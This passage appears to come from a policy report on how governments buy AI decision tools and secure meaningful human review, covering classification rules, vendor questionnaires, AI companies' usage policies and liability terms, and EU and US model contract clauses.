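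Some agencies changed the classification instead. The Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision or action. But classification matters more in practice than the waiver process. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a reworked edition of the government's 2025 list, counts 110 systems that agencies presumed high-impact and then classed as not high-impact, about one for every four of the 445 they classed as high-impact.

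The classifications also vary widely between departments. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, according to GovExec (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported two, out of its nearly 450 uses of AI. FedScoop notes that the published information does not show whether the health department misclassified anything. Differences in the departments' work may explain some of the gap, but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

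In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Clara Langevin (2026) doubts that agencies will apply the rules evenly. Langevin finds that M-25-21 gives agencies more discretion than the Biden-era memo it replaced, and that well-staffed agencies will more easily use that discretion responsibly. The earlier memo also required agencies to notify affected people and let them opt out of some AI decisions. M-25-21 drops both requirements, so people may have to rely on an appeal without having known that AI was involved.

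### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government uses a score to decide how much human involvement a system needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into production, and to update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change.

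The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes the assessment as an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, the type of decision, its impact and the data. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the project at one of four levels. The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Projects at level 2 or above need peer review.

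A department cannot avoid these rules by promising human review. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that they cover systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Carrying out the required measures also does not lower a project's impact level, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, so a department that adds a reviewer because level 3 requires one cannot then reclassify the project as level 2.

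This is stricter than the European approach, under which the rules don't apply to a decision that gets meaningful review. But the department answers the questionnaire itself, and if it underestimates how serious a wrong refusal is, it could end up at a level that requires no human decision-maker. Publishing the answers at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

### What the questionnaires ask

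Many local governments in the US have borrowed their questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network that San José founded in November 2023. By August 2025, the coalition had more than 850 member agencies. Its two most relevant templates are the AI FactSheet, which vendors fill in, and the Vendor Agreement, which supplies standard contract terms. In its guide, the coalition tells agencies to give both to their purchasing teams. The coalition says the standard terms are meant to give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues".

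Several FactSheet questions are relevant to human review but don't mention it. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks vendors to describe a product's settings, which should show whether refusals are sent automatically or only after a reviewer checks them. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, which appears to use the same template, asks about performance and bias.

| Question | Who asks it | The least a vendor can answer | How the buyer can check |
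|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the technology augment or replace human decision-making?" | San José | "Yes" | Not needed, because the question only identifies AI |
| "What biases does the tool exhibit and how does it handle that bias?" | Sacramento County | A general assurance that it tests for bias | Ask for the test results and method |
| "How can the user monitor performance in the deployment environment?" | Sacramento County | "Through a dashboard" | Ask to see the dashboard and export a log |
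| "please describe all configuration options and default settings" | GovAI Coalition | A list of settings | Leave a case unopened in a demonstration and see what happens |
| "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" | Sacramento County | A figure | Run the tool on the buyer's own cases |

Only the last two questions require an answer specific enough to prove wrong. But a performance figure describes only the tool, so a vendor could truthfully report 95% accuracy without knowing whether any customer's staff catch its errors.

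The layout of a form can also encourage thin answers. The American Civil Liberties Union uses its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) for its own purchases. The form gives vendors columns for "Yes", "No" and "N/A", followed by space for comments. Some entries clearly need more than a tick, such as one about the demographics of speakers in the training data. For the rest, the buyer has to decide whether a tick with no comment is acceptable. The Washington, D.C. government asks for prose as well. Its *AI Procurement Handbook* includes a FactSheet template and gives bidders a separate heading for "System Management and Oversight".

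IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2025, is broader. It guides public buyers through defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, and negotiating and monitoring the contract. Buyers can raise human review at several of these stages, but they still have to work out which questions fit their own situation, because a general standard can't cover details such as the benefits agency's reviewers needing to see payslips.

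UK guidance addresses most of its questions about human review to the public body. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control "at the right stages" and to have people validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. Procurement policy note PPN 017 gives buyers sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether AI forms part of the service. Bidders can largely answer these questions with "yes" or "no".

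The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools, contains more useful questions. They cover what information the tool gives the decision-maker, what people decide and review, what training they need and how affected people can appeal. Departments normally fill in the template for a tool they already have, but a buyer could put the same questions to vendors during the tender, when vendors could still lose the contract over a bad answer.

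### Purchases that never reach the questionnaire

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 employees of seven US cities. It found that cities often acquire AI without going through a conventional procurement process, so officials may never ask these questions. The sample is too small to show how common this is across the country, but the finding is plausible. A manager can buy a cheap subscription on a payment card or accept a free trial, and a vendor can add AI to software that the city already licenses.

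That last route could affect the benefits agency even if it ran a perfect tender for its main tool. If the supplier of its case-management software adds a button that summarises claim files, reviewers with ninety seconds per claim will probably use it, and may then be checking one AI output against another. OMB tells federal agencies to consider requiring notice before vendors add AI features, but M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as an ordinary word processor.

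There is less research on what happens when vendors do fill in the forms. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a qualitative study of the GovAI FactSheet, points to limited evidence on how people produce, interpret and use such documents in practice. The number of agencies that have adopted a form is therefore weak evidence that it leads them to buy better systems.

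### Rewriting a weak question

Suppose the benefits agency's draft questionnaire asks, "Does the system support human review of all decisions?" Every vendor will answer "yes", including one whose tool sends out unopened refusals at five o'clock. The agency could ask this instead:

> We will supply 20 anonymised claims on the day. Use them to show us what a reviewer sees before confirming or changing a recommended refusal. Leave five unopened, and show us what the system does with them at the end of the working day under its default settings. Export the log for all 20. For two current customers we may contact, state how many recommendations their reviewers handled and changed in the last three months, and how review times varied.

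Agency staff can check the first three parts by watching the demonstration and reading the log. If the five unopened claims produce five refusal letters, the vendor's "yes" was misleading. Because the agency supplies the claims on the day, the vendor can't rehearse with easy ones. The agency should bring a couple of its reviewers, who will notice quickly if the screen leaves out something they need.

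The customer figures need more care, because a customer whose reviewers change 1% of recommendations may have an excellent tool or inattentive staff. The agency cannot tell which from the percentage alone, but it can ask the customer about it. The requirement also favours established vendors, because a new company may have no customers to name. The agency could let such a company run a short pilot and report the same figures from that.

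The request for proposals should state how many marks each part carries. The agency might give none for a written assurance, half for a successful demonstration and the rest for figures that a customer confirms. It could also make it a condition of bidding that the system holds back refusals until a person has reviewed them, so that a low price cannot make up for failing to meet this requirement.

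The vendor can show that its software allows a careful review, but the agency sets the reviewers' workload. Before inviting bids, the agency should decide how many claims each reviewer will handle, and ask vendors to demonstrate a review at that pace.

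## How vendors' terms assign the duty to review

The benefits agency will probably take on a duty to review under terms written by a vendor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish rules that require customers to keep a person involved in high-stakes decisions. Their standard terms also make customers responsible for how they use a model's output.

The agency may never deal with these companies directly, because a smaller vendor could build the benefits tool on one of their models and sell it under its own name. The model company's rules would still matter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers the end users of products built on its Claude models. The agency can't tell which rules it has to follow to keep the tool running unless it knows which model the tool uses.

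### What the usage policies require

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. They apply to recommendations in 11 "high-risk" areas, including hiring, insurance and eligibility for public benefits. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI helped produce the decision. The rules took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in vendors' terms.

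The other three companies cover human review in a sentence or two. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list the areas where customers may not automate high-stakes actions without human review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar ban for "high-risk domains". Microsoft puts its version in a code of conduct for business customers (April 2025 edition).

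| Company | Rule for high-stakes uses | What it specifies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it | Training or experience in the field, any licence the law requires, and authority to change the recommendation |
| OpenAI | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Nothing for most decisions; a licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that requires a licence |
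| Microsoft | No decisions or actions with a consequential impact on people "without appropriate human oversight" | Nothing |
| Google | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision" | Nothing |

All four rules would cover the benefits tool, but they differ on which of the agency's possible arrangements they would allow. If refusals that no reviewer has opened go out at five o'clock, the agency breaks Anthropic's rule and almost certainly OpenAI's. Under Google's rule, it could argue that a manager watching a dashboard all afternoon was supervising, and Microsoft's word "appropriate" allows the same argument. Only Anthropic's rule gives the agency much to measure its six reviewers against. Its wording is close to the ICO's criteria on competence and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload.

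The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in force in November 2025 banned automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The current version widens the rule to cover "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. The change matters for AI agents because they carry out tasks as well as give recommendations. An agent that stops a payment while it waits for a missing document has taken such a step, even if nobody at the agency considers it a decision.

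Anthropic's rule has also become broader. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded business-to-business use, so a company that used Claude to rank job applicants for its own managers might have concluded that the requirements did not apply. They now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, which includes ranking candidates.

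### Approvals, summaries and personal accounts

Where the law allows, Anthropic exempts high-risk recommendations from review if they are wholly favourable to the person, such as granting a public benefit or paying an insurance claim. If the benefits agency's tool recommended full approval for 1,200 of the day's 1,800 claims, this exemption could leave the six reviewers with 100 cases each, and four and a half minutes per case instead of ninety seconds.

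Under the exemption, an underpayment can go unreviewed if it looks like a full approval. Anthropic says that a partial approval or a reduced amount is not wholly favourable, but if the tool overlooks a child in the household and recommends the basic rate, nobody will discover the shortfall without opening the file. An overpayment can also harm a claimant if the agency later demands the money back. The exemption doesn't change data protection law either. Under the UK rules, an approval that no person considered would probably still be a solely automated decision.

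A second exclusion covers internal drafting, research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. This means nobody has to check an AI summary of a claim file, even though a hurried reviewer may read nothing else.

OpenAI's consumer terms, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply to staff who use a personal ChatGPT account. They forbid any use of output about someone that could affect them legally or materially, for instance in deciding whether they get credit, a job or housing. A caseworker who pasted a claim into a personal account to help decide it would break this rule even if they checked the answer carefully. The business rules permit the same use with human review.

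### Who pays when an output is wrong

The usage policies set out when a person must be involved, and the commercial terms cover what happens between vendor and customer afterwards. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", and to tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. The same clause appears in the Anthropic terms that a reseller lists for US federal agencies.

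In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate. In its older *Business Terms*, OpenAI had told customers to evaluate outputs "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Dropping those words probably changed little, since the duty to evaluate remained and the usage policies cover human review separately.

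The duty is more specific for some products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to exercise independent judgement about a patient without relying "primarily or solely" on the output. Customers who use OpenAI's agents must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. Microsoft requires customers who build autonomous systems to include controls for monitoring them, detecting anomalies and intervening, especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible.

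Three other kinds of clause make it hard for a customer to recover money when an output turns out to be wrong:

- **A disclaimer of accuracy.** Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate or complete. OpenAI's agreement has a similar disclaimer, though it does warrant that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. Synthedia, in *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, quotes Google Workspace terms under which outputs are not intended to meet the customer's legal or regulatory obligations.
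- **A cap on liability.** Anthropic limits most claims to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes indirect losses. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* reports the same limit in OpenAI's agreement of January 2026.
- **A narrow indemnity.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that its services or outputs infringe intellectual property. Google Cloud describes its own indemnities for generative AI in similar terms, and makes them depend on the customer following responsible AI practices.

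Suppose the agency built its tool itself on Claude, paying Anthropic £150,000 a year, and the tool misread one type of payslip for three months. Reopening 6,000 refusals at £50 each would cost £300,000. To recover any of that, the agency would first have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise, which is difficult when Anthropic never promised accuracy. Even then, it could recover at most £150,000, and only if the cost counted as a direct loss. The indemnity wouldn't help, because it covers copyright claims, not claims over wrongly refused applications.

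These terms are easier to defend for a general-purpose model than for a finished benefits tool. Anthropic doesn't see the agency's case files, train its reviewers or know the rules for each benefit, and it charges the agency the same rates as a customer who drafts newsletters. The vendor of a benefits tool chose its purpose, designed its interface and presumably tested it on claims. If that vendor copies Anthropic's disclaimer into its own contract, the agency bears the risk of errors that only the vendor could have found.

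A contract also can't settle every question of responsibility, as the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores showed. Disclaimers divide losses between the two companies but don't remove either company's duties under data protection law or the AI Act.

### If the customer's review is nominal

A customer whose reviewers click through cases without considering them may have lost its vendor's permission to use the model. This is fairly clear under Anthropic's policy, because such a review is not meaningful. An OpenAI customer could argue that "human review" has no minimum standard, but that would be awkward to defend to people whose claims nobody had read.

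Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to use that violates the Usage Policy, and pay any resulting judgment. The liability cap does not apply to this indemnity. If claimants sued both the agency and Anthropic over refusals that nobody had meaningfully reviewed, the agency could have to pay for both defences. The indemnity would not apply to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement. US federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities, so this clause would ordinarily not bind them.

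OpenAI's May 2025 agreement goes further in one respect, requiring the customer to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to any application the customer has built on OpenAI's models, whether or not the customer broke a rule. Careful review would make such a claim less likely but would not remove the obligation. The company that sells the benefits tool would normally owe this indemnity, and it may try to pass the cost on to the agency.

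A vendor can also cut off access. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow its service, or suspend or terminate its access, and accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. Microsoft may withdraw access "at Microsoft's sole discretion". For an agency with 1,800 claims a day, losing the tool without notice could delay payments to people who had no part in any violation.

Vendors are unlikely to discover nominal review on their own. They can monitor a model's inputs and outputs, but the review happens later, usually in the agency's own software. Customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about their use of the service, but evidence would probably emerge more often through a complaint, a leak or a lawsuit. By then it would be too late to help the claimants, though a log showing that reviewers spent twenty seconds on each refusal would help the vendor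 shift the blame to the customer.

A customer's duties can change during a contract. Anthropic can generally update its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, and Microsoft expects customers to follow the latest edition of its code. An employer that relied on Anthropic's business-to-business exclusion in 2025 would have needed a review process by November 2026.

### When the vendor supplies the reviewers

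In some contracts the vendor also does the reviewing. A large-scale example is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched in six states in January 2026. CMS runs Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Under the model, technology companies use AI to help assess whether certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, meet Medicare's coverage rules.

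Under the model, software may help with the assessment, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not qualify. The vendor supplies that clinician, so it can't blame the customer for failing to provide reviewers. This solves one of the benefits agency's problems. Requiring the reviewer to be a licensed clinician is also stricter than what most usage policies require.

Critics, including doctors' groups and members of Congress, object to how CMS pays the companies. Each company receives a share of the spending that its reviews save Medicare, so it has a financial reason to refuse requests. It also employs the clinicians who are supposed to stop wrong refusals. The company can influence them without telling them to refuse more often, because it decides how many cases each one handles and whether a manager talks to those who approve an unusual number of requests.

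CMS replies that the companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, and that it audits them, adjusts their payments based on the quality of their work, and can penalise inappropriate refusals. Doctors can resubmit a request with more evidence, and refused patients keep their appeal rights. CMS adds that the model addresses a real problem, since doctors paid for each treatment can profit from unnecessary ones.

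These safeguards would work best if CMS had independent clinicians re-decide a random sample of refusals without seeing the company's conclusion. Appeals are a weaker check because they miss every patient who gives up or pays for the treatment some other way. An audit reaches only some cases, while the payment formula affects them all. CMS could reduce the conflict by paying a fixed fee per review, although the company would then gain by reviewing faster.

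The benefits agency would face the same choice if its vendor offered to supply reviewers. It would need to ask how the vendor pays them, who sets their targets, and whether the vendor earns more when the reviewers agree with the tool.

### Promises of human checking

Buyers sometimes wrongly assume that a supplier's staff have adequately checked its work. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000. Its report for the employment department examined the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. An academic noticed that the report cited nonexistent works, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI tool. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

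Deloitte had failed to check its work, and the client got the refund without having to prove that Deloitte had lied about human review. A client that hires a professional firm assumes that someone will read the footnotes. The errors were also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up a reference. If the benefits agency's reviewers had approved the same number of wrong refusals without properly checking them, each error would have been in a separate file that no outside academic could read.

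A supplier that says people check every output when they don't is making a false statement of fact, which the law can address without special rules on AI. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. In a related case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to help. DoNotPay settled and agreed to pay $193,000. The case concerned the quality of the AI, not a claim that people had reviewed its output.

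Review in name only is harder to prosecute than fabricated review, because someone did sign. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued. Cigna disputed the reporting and described the process as a simple way to check billing codes and speed up payment. Both sides could accept that a doctor had approved every rejection but still dispute whether that approval counted as review.

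Some vendors' rules also restrict deception about AI's role. Microsoft requires enough disclosure that users are unlikely to believe a person made an AI-generated decision. An agency may be breaking that rule, and misleading the claimant, if its letters say "an officer has considered your claim" when the officer only clicked "confirm". Google bans claims that a human alone created AI-generated content if the purpose is to deceive.

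### When the vendor insists on human control

In most of these contracts, the vendor asks for human review and the buyer agrees to it, at least formally. In early 2026, however, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed publicly about who should decide how Claude could be used. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted the contract to include two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of people in the US and one for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

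Anthropic refused to give up the exceptions. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the department responded on 27 February by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. The label can restrict or discourage the use of a company's products by federal agencies and defence contractors. Anthropic went to court in March. In preliminary rulings, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation later that month, and an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation under another statute.

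The department already had a rule on human control, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department could cite the directive as evidence that it took human judgement seriously. Anthropic could reply that the department can rewrite its own directive, but would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change a contract term.

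OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the designation. The contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction gives OpenAI a contractual claim if the department breaks its own rules, but much less protection if the department relaxes them. OpenAI's current usage policies also require national security customers to preserve human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force", and prohibit using its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

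The department's strongest argument is that elected officials and the commanders under them are accountable for the use of force, and courts and Congress can examine what they do. A private company answers mainly to its owners and can change its policy at any time. If its software is part of an operation, a disagreement over the meaning of "fully autonomous" could leave soldiers without a tool they depend on. If several vendors set different exceptions, the military would also have several sets of rules for the same kind of mission.

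Anthropic's best argument was that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The developer of a model is well placed to know how it fails, and companies routinely refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe. The law may also permit things that were impractical when legislators wrote it, such as assembling a detailed picture of millions of people's lives from data that anyone can buy. On this view, a vendor that accepts "all lawful purposes" ends up helping with such uses until the law addresses them.

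Both arguments have force, but they support different rights. A vendor's knowledge of its model justifies stating in advance what the model is unfit for and declining to sell it for those uses. That knowledge is a poor basis for supervising individual operations, which the vendor usually can't see and for which it doesn't answer to the public. The buyer's accountability justifies its control over each decision, but doesn't oblige any particular company to supply the technology. Punishing a company for refusing a contract term goes well beyond buying from someone else, and may make other vendors less willing to disclose their systems' limits.

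Anthropic's policy still prohibits weapons development and battlefield surveillance, but the company may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can also approve exceptions for specific partners. A government buyer therefore can't tell from the published policies alone how much human control its contract will require.

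## Clauses that buyers use to secure oversight

Vendors' standard terms make the customer responsible for checking outputs, but they do little to ensure that the product lets anyone check them properly. Buyers who want that assurance have to write it into the contract. Several governments have published clauses for this purpose, and the EU's set for high-risk AI includes an article on human oversight. The US General Services Administration (GSA) clause has been in force since 19 October 2026.

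### What the EU clauses require of the system

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary schedule that a public buyer can attach to its main contract. The Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position, and it leaves full responsibility with whoever adopts them. A buyer may also apply them to algorithms outside the AI Act's definition of AI, which is useful for simple scoring tools.

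Article 7 of the clauses covers human oversight and takes nearly all its wording from Article 14 of the AI Act. Under Article 14(1), the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(2) gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 14(3) requires measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the model clauses repeat all five:

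- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

The benefits agency could check the fourth ability most easily, by testing whether the software lets a reviewer change a recommended refusal. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to verify. A vendor could print "AI can make mistakes" above every recommendation and argue that it had done its part. Nothing in the article would help the agency show that its reviewers had soon stopped noticing the message.

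All five abilities concern what the system makes possible, so a tool could provide them even in an office where six people have ninety seconds per claim. The Act makes deployers responsible for staffing and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The model clauses also omit the provider's option under Article 14 to leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Article 7 of the clauses keeps the words "either one or both" but describes only measures that the supplier takes before delivery. What the vendor expects of the buyer's staff is more likely to appear in the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. Those instructions arrive with the system, so the agency should ask for a draft before it signs. If the draft assumes ten minutes per claim, the agency will learn in time that six reviewers will not be enough.

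The supplier's duty to manage risks has a similar limit. It covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and an overloaded review team is mostly outside that. One definition gives the buyer some leverage, though. The supplier must also assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, and the buyer writes down the intended purpose. Suppose the agency writes that the tool supports a reviewer who reads the claim file before deciding. Confirming refusals unread then becomes a predictable misuse, and the vendor has to consider how its design could discourage it. (The definition sends readers to Annex B for the intended purpose, but the form for it is in Annex A. A buyer should correct the slip before anyone argues about it.)

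Article 7 ends with an optional paragraph that requires the supplier to implement at least the measures in Annex F before delivery. Annex F contains only a one-sentence instruction to describe the measures and a blank space. If an agency deletes the paragraph, or keeps it but leaves the annex blank, it has a right to "appropriate" interface tools but will have to argue about what is appropriate after it has paid for them.

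The Commission also publishes a light version of the clauses for systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. Article 14 does not apply to those systems, so a buyer who wants the supplier to design for oversight has to require it in the contract. The supplier's obligations are lighter under this version, which suits a tool that sorts incoming post. The benefits agency could not reduce anyone's legal duties by using it, because the agency's tool would be high-risk under the Act whichever version was attached to the contract.

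### When the AI Act's own duties begin

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including public benefits, recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as toys. High-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market when the rules start have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

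If an agency signs a contract in December 2026, the vendor will have no duty under Article 14 for a year, and possibly for more than three years if the tool is already on sale. The model clauses cover that period because they bind the supplier from delivery until the contract ends. The agency can justify requiring oversight in 2027 because claimants will be getting refusals that year, though a vendor may object that the law won't require it until later.

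The definition of "delivery" is a weak point. In the model clauses, it means the moment when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready for use. The schedule doesn't require the buyer to agree. The agency could add an acceptance test to its main contract and pay nothing until the system passes. The clauses already require the supplier to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to do so in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks.

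### Logs

Article 5 of the model clauses requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or which may lead to a substantial modification of the system. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end.

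The European Commission's text makes real-time access to logs optional for the buyer. Without it, the buyer can still demand any information needed to show that the supplier is complying, but would have to wait and perhaps argue for it. The buyer should keep the option, because otherwise it could learn only late in a three-year contract that refusals had doubled in the second month.

The contract should also specify what the log must contain. The article covers events in the AI system, so a vendor could comply by recording only inputs, outputs and error messages. To find out whether anyone reviewed a claim, the agency needs to know when a reviewer opened it, which documents they looked at, what the tool recommended, and what the reviewer decided and when. If reviewers work in the agency's own case-management software, the AI vendor never sees those events. The two systems then need a common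 case number so that the agency can match each recommendation with the reviewer's decision.

### Audits, and who pays for them

Article 20 lets the buyer audit the supplier once per calendar year or in connection with a substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer can conduct the audit itself or hire an independent auditor.

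Suppose the agency hires an auditor for £30,000, and the vendor spends £10,000 assisting with the audit. The agency pays the auditor whatever the result. It also owes the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit reveals that the vendor has failed to perform its obligations. The audit would therefore cost the agency about £40,000, or £30,000 if it reveals such a failure. The vendor may not suspend its work over a dispute about the fee.

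The buyer then writes a report, sets a reasonable period for repairs and may publish the conclusions. Publication could help other agencies that use the same product, since most of them could not afford their own audit. A supplier that misses the deadline is in default "by operation of law". In civil-law countries, that generally means the buyer can use its remedies for default without sending another formal notice. An agency contracting under English law would need to specify the consequences, such as a price reduction or a right to terminate.

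The audit article has a more serious drafting problem than the one about annexes. The audit covers all the supplier's obligations under the schedule, but the duty to repair defects applies where the supplier has not complied with "the obligations under this article". Read literally, this would require the supplier to correct a failure to let the auditor into the building, but not a review screen that hides the payslips. A court might well read the sentence more broadly, and a separate article requires the supplier to correct any non-conformity it becomes aware of. Replacing "this article" with "these clauses" would fix the problem.

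However well the agency drafts these rights, they cover only the vendor's half of the review step. The auditor checks whether the vendor built the screen, kept the logs and assessed the risks. A vendor that did all this passes even if the agency's reviewers confirm every refusal in four seconds, so a minister who hears that "the system passed its annual audit" learns nothing about the reviewers. The logs may well show the four seconds, but no clause obliges the agency to act on them. This is normal, because buyers seldom write penalties against themselves into a contract.

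### The American clause in three versions

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, has changed considerably since GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. GSA had planned to add the clause to its main schedule of contracts that spring. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed this and extended the comment period to 3 April after an outcry from contractors. GSA released a second draft on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August, and issued the final text on 28 September.

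| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purchases it covers | AI capabilities of any kind | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
| Oversight by the government | "a means" to implement oversight, intervention and traceability | Duties on transparency and auditability | "commercially reasonable means" to implement them for the contracted use |
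| Intermediate steps | A summary with decision points, the choice of model and reasons for it, and links to sources | Disclosure of intermediate steps | A summary of the steps the system records |
| Vendor staff seeing government data | Only where strictly necessary, with a log the government can see | Automated controls to stop staff seeing it in normal operation | Access for support, security and similar providers as far as the contract requires |
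| Testing by the government | Automated tests at any time, with its own benchmarks | Much the same | Still allowed |

The change in scope may matter most for human review. The March draft would have covered a statistical model that scores benefit claims. The later versions cover only language models and products built on them, which excludes many of the tools governments use to rank or score people. A federal agency buying one of those tools must still follow the White House's purchasing memo, M-25-22, but cannot rely on this clause for a right to oversight.

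The American clause has always said little about oversight. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the final sentence, which requires the model to provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". Unlike the EU clauses, which at least list what an overseer must be able to do, this sentence leaves that to the agency and the vendor. The phrase "commercially reasonable" also lets the vendor argue that a feature would cost too much.

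The duty to summarise intermediate steps is more useful, and the EU clauses have no equally concrete equivalent. Suppose the benefits tool uses a language model that reads a payslip, looks up the income rule, does a calculation and recommends a refusal. Under the March draft, the reviewer would have had a link to the rule and the relevant excerpt, and could have quickly seen if the tool had used last year's threshold. The final clause requires a summary in any user interface and through a documented programming interface that also gives access to an audit trail. But the summary covers only the steps that the system records. A vendor whose system records "document read, rule applied, refuse" could arguably comply while giving the reviewer nothing to check.

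MeriTalk adds that the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. That limit seems sensible, because a vendor can say fairly reliably which document its system retrieved and what figures it used, but much less about why the model gave one fact more weight than another. A fluent but wrong explanation might also make a reviewer less careful than no explanation would. An agency should therefore focus on specifying what the system must record.

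### What contractors objected to

In the first two drafts, confidentiality requirements conflicted with human review. The March version called for "eyes off" handling of government data, and the June version went further by listing automated processing "without human content review" among the required controls. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that the draft counted model outputs as government data. A consultancy that used a language model to prepare a report would have had to stop its own staff from reading the result. The Coalition, which represents contractors, asked GSA to limit the restriction to people with back-end access to the system, and to say whether vendors could still have people check outputs for safety and quality.

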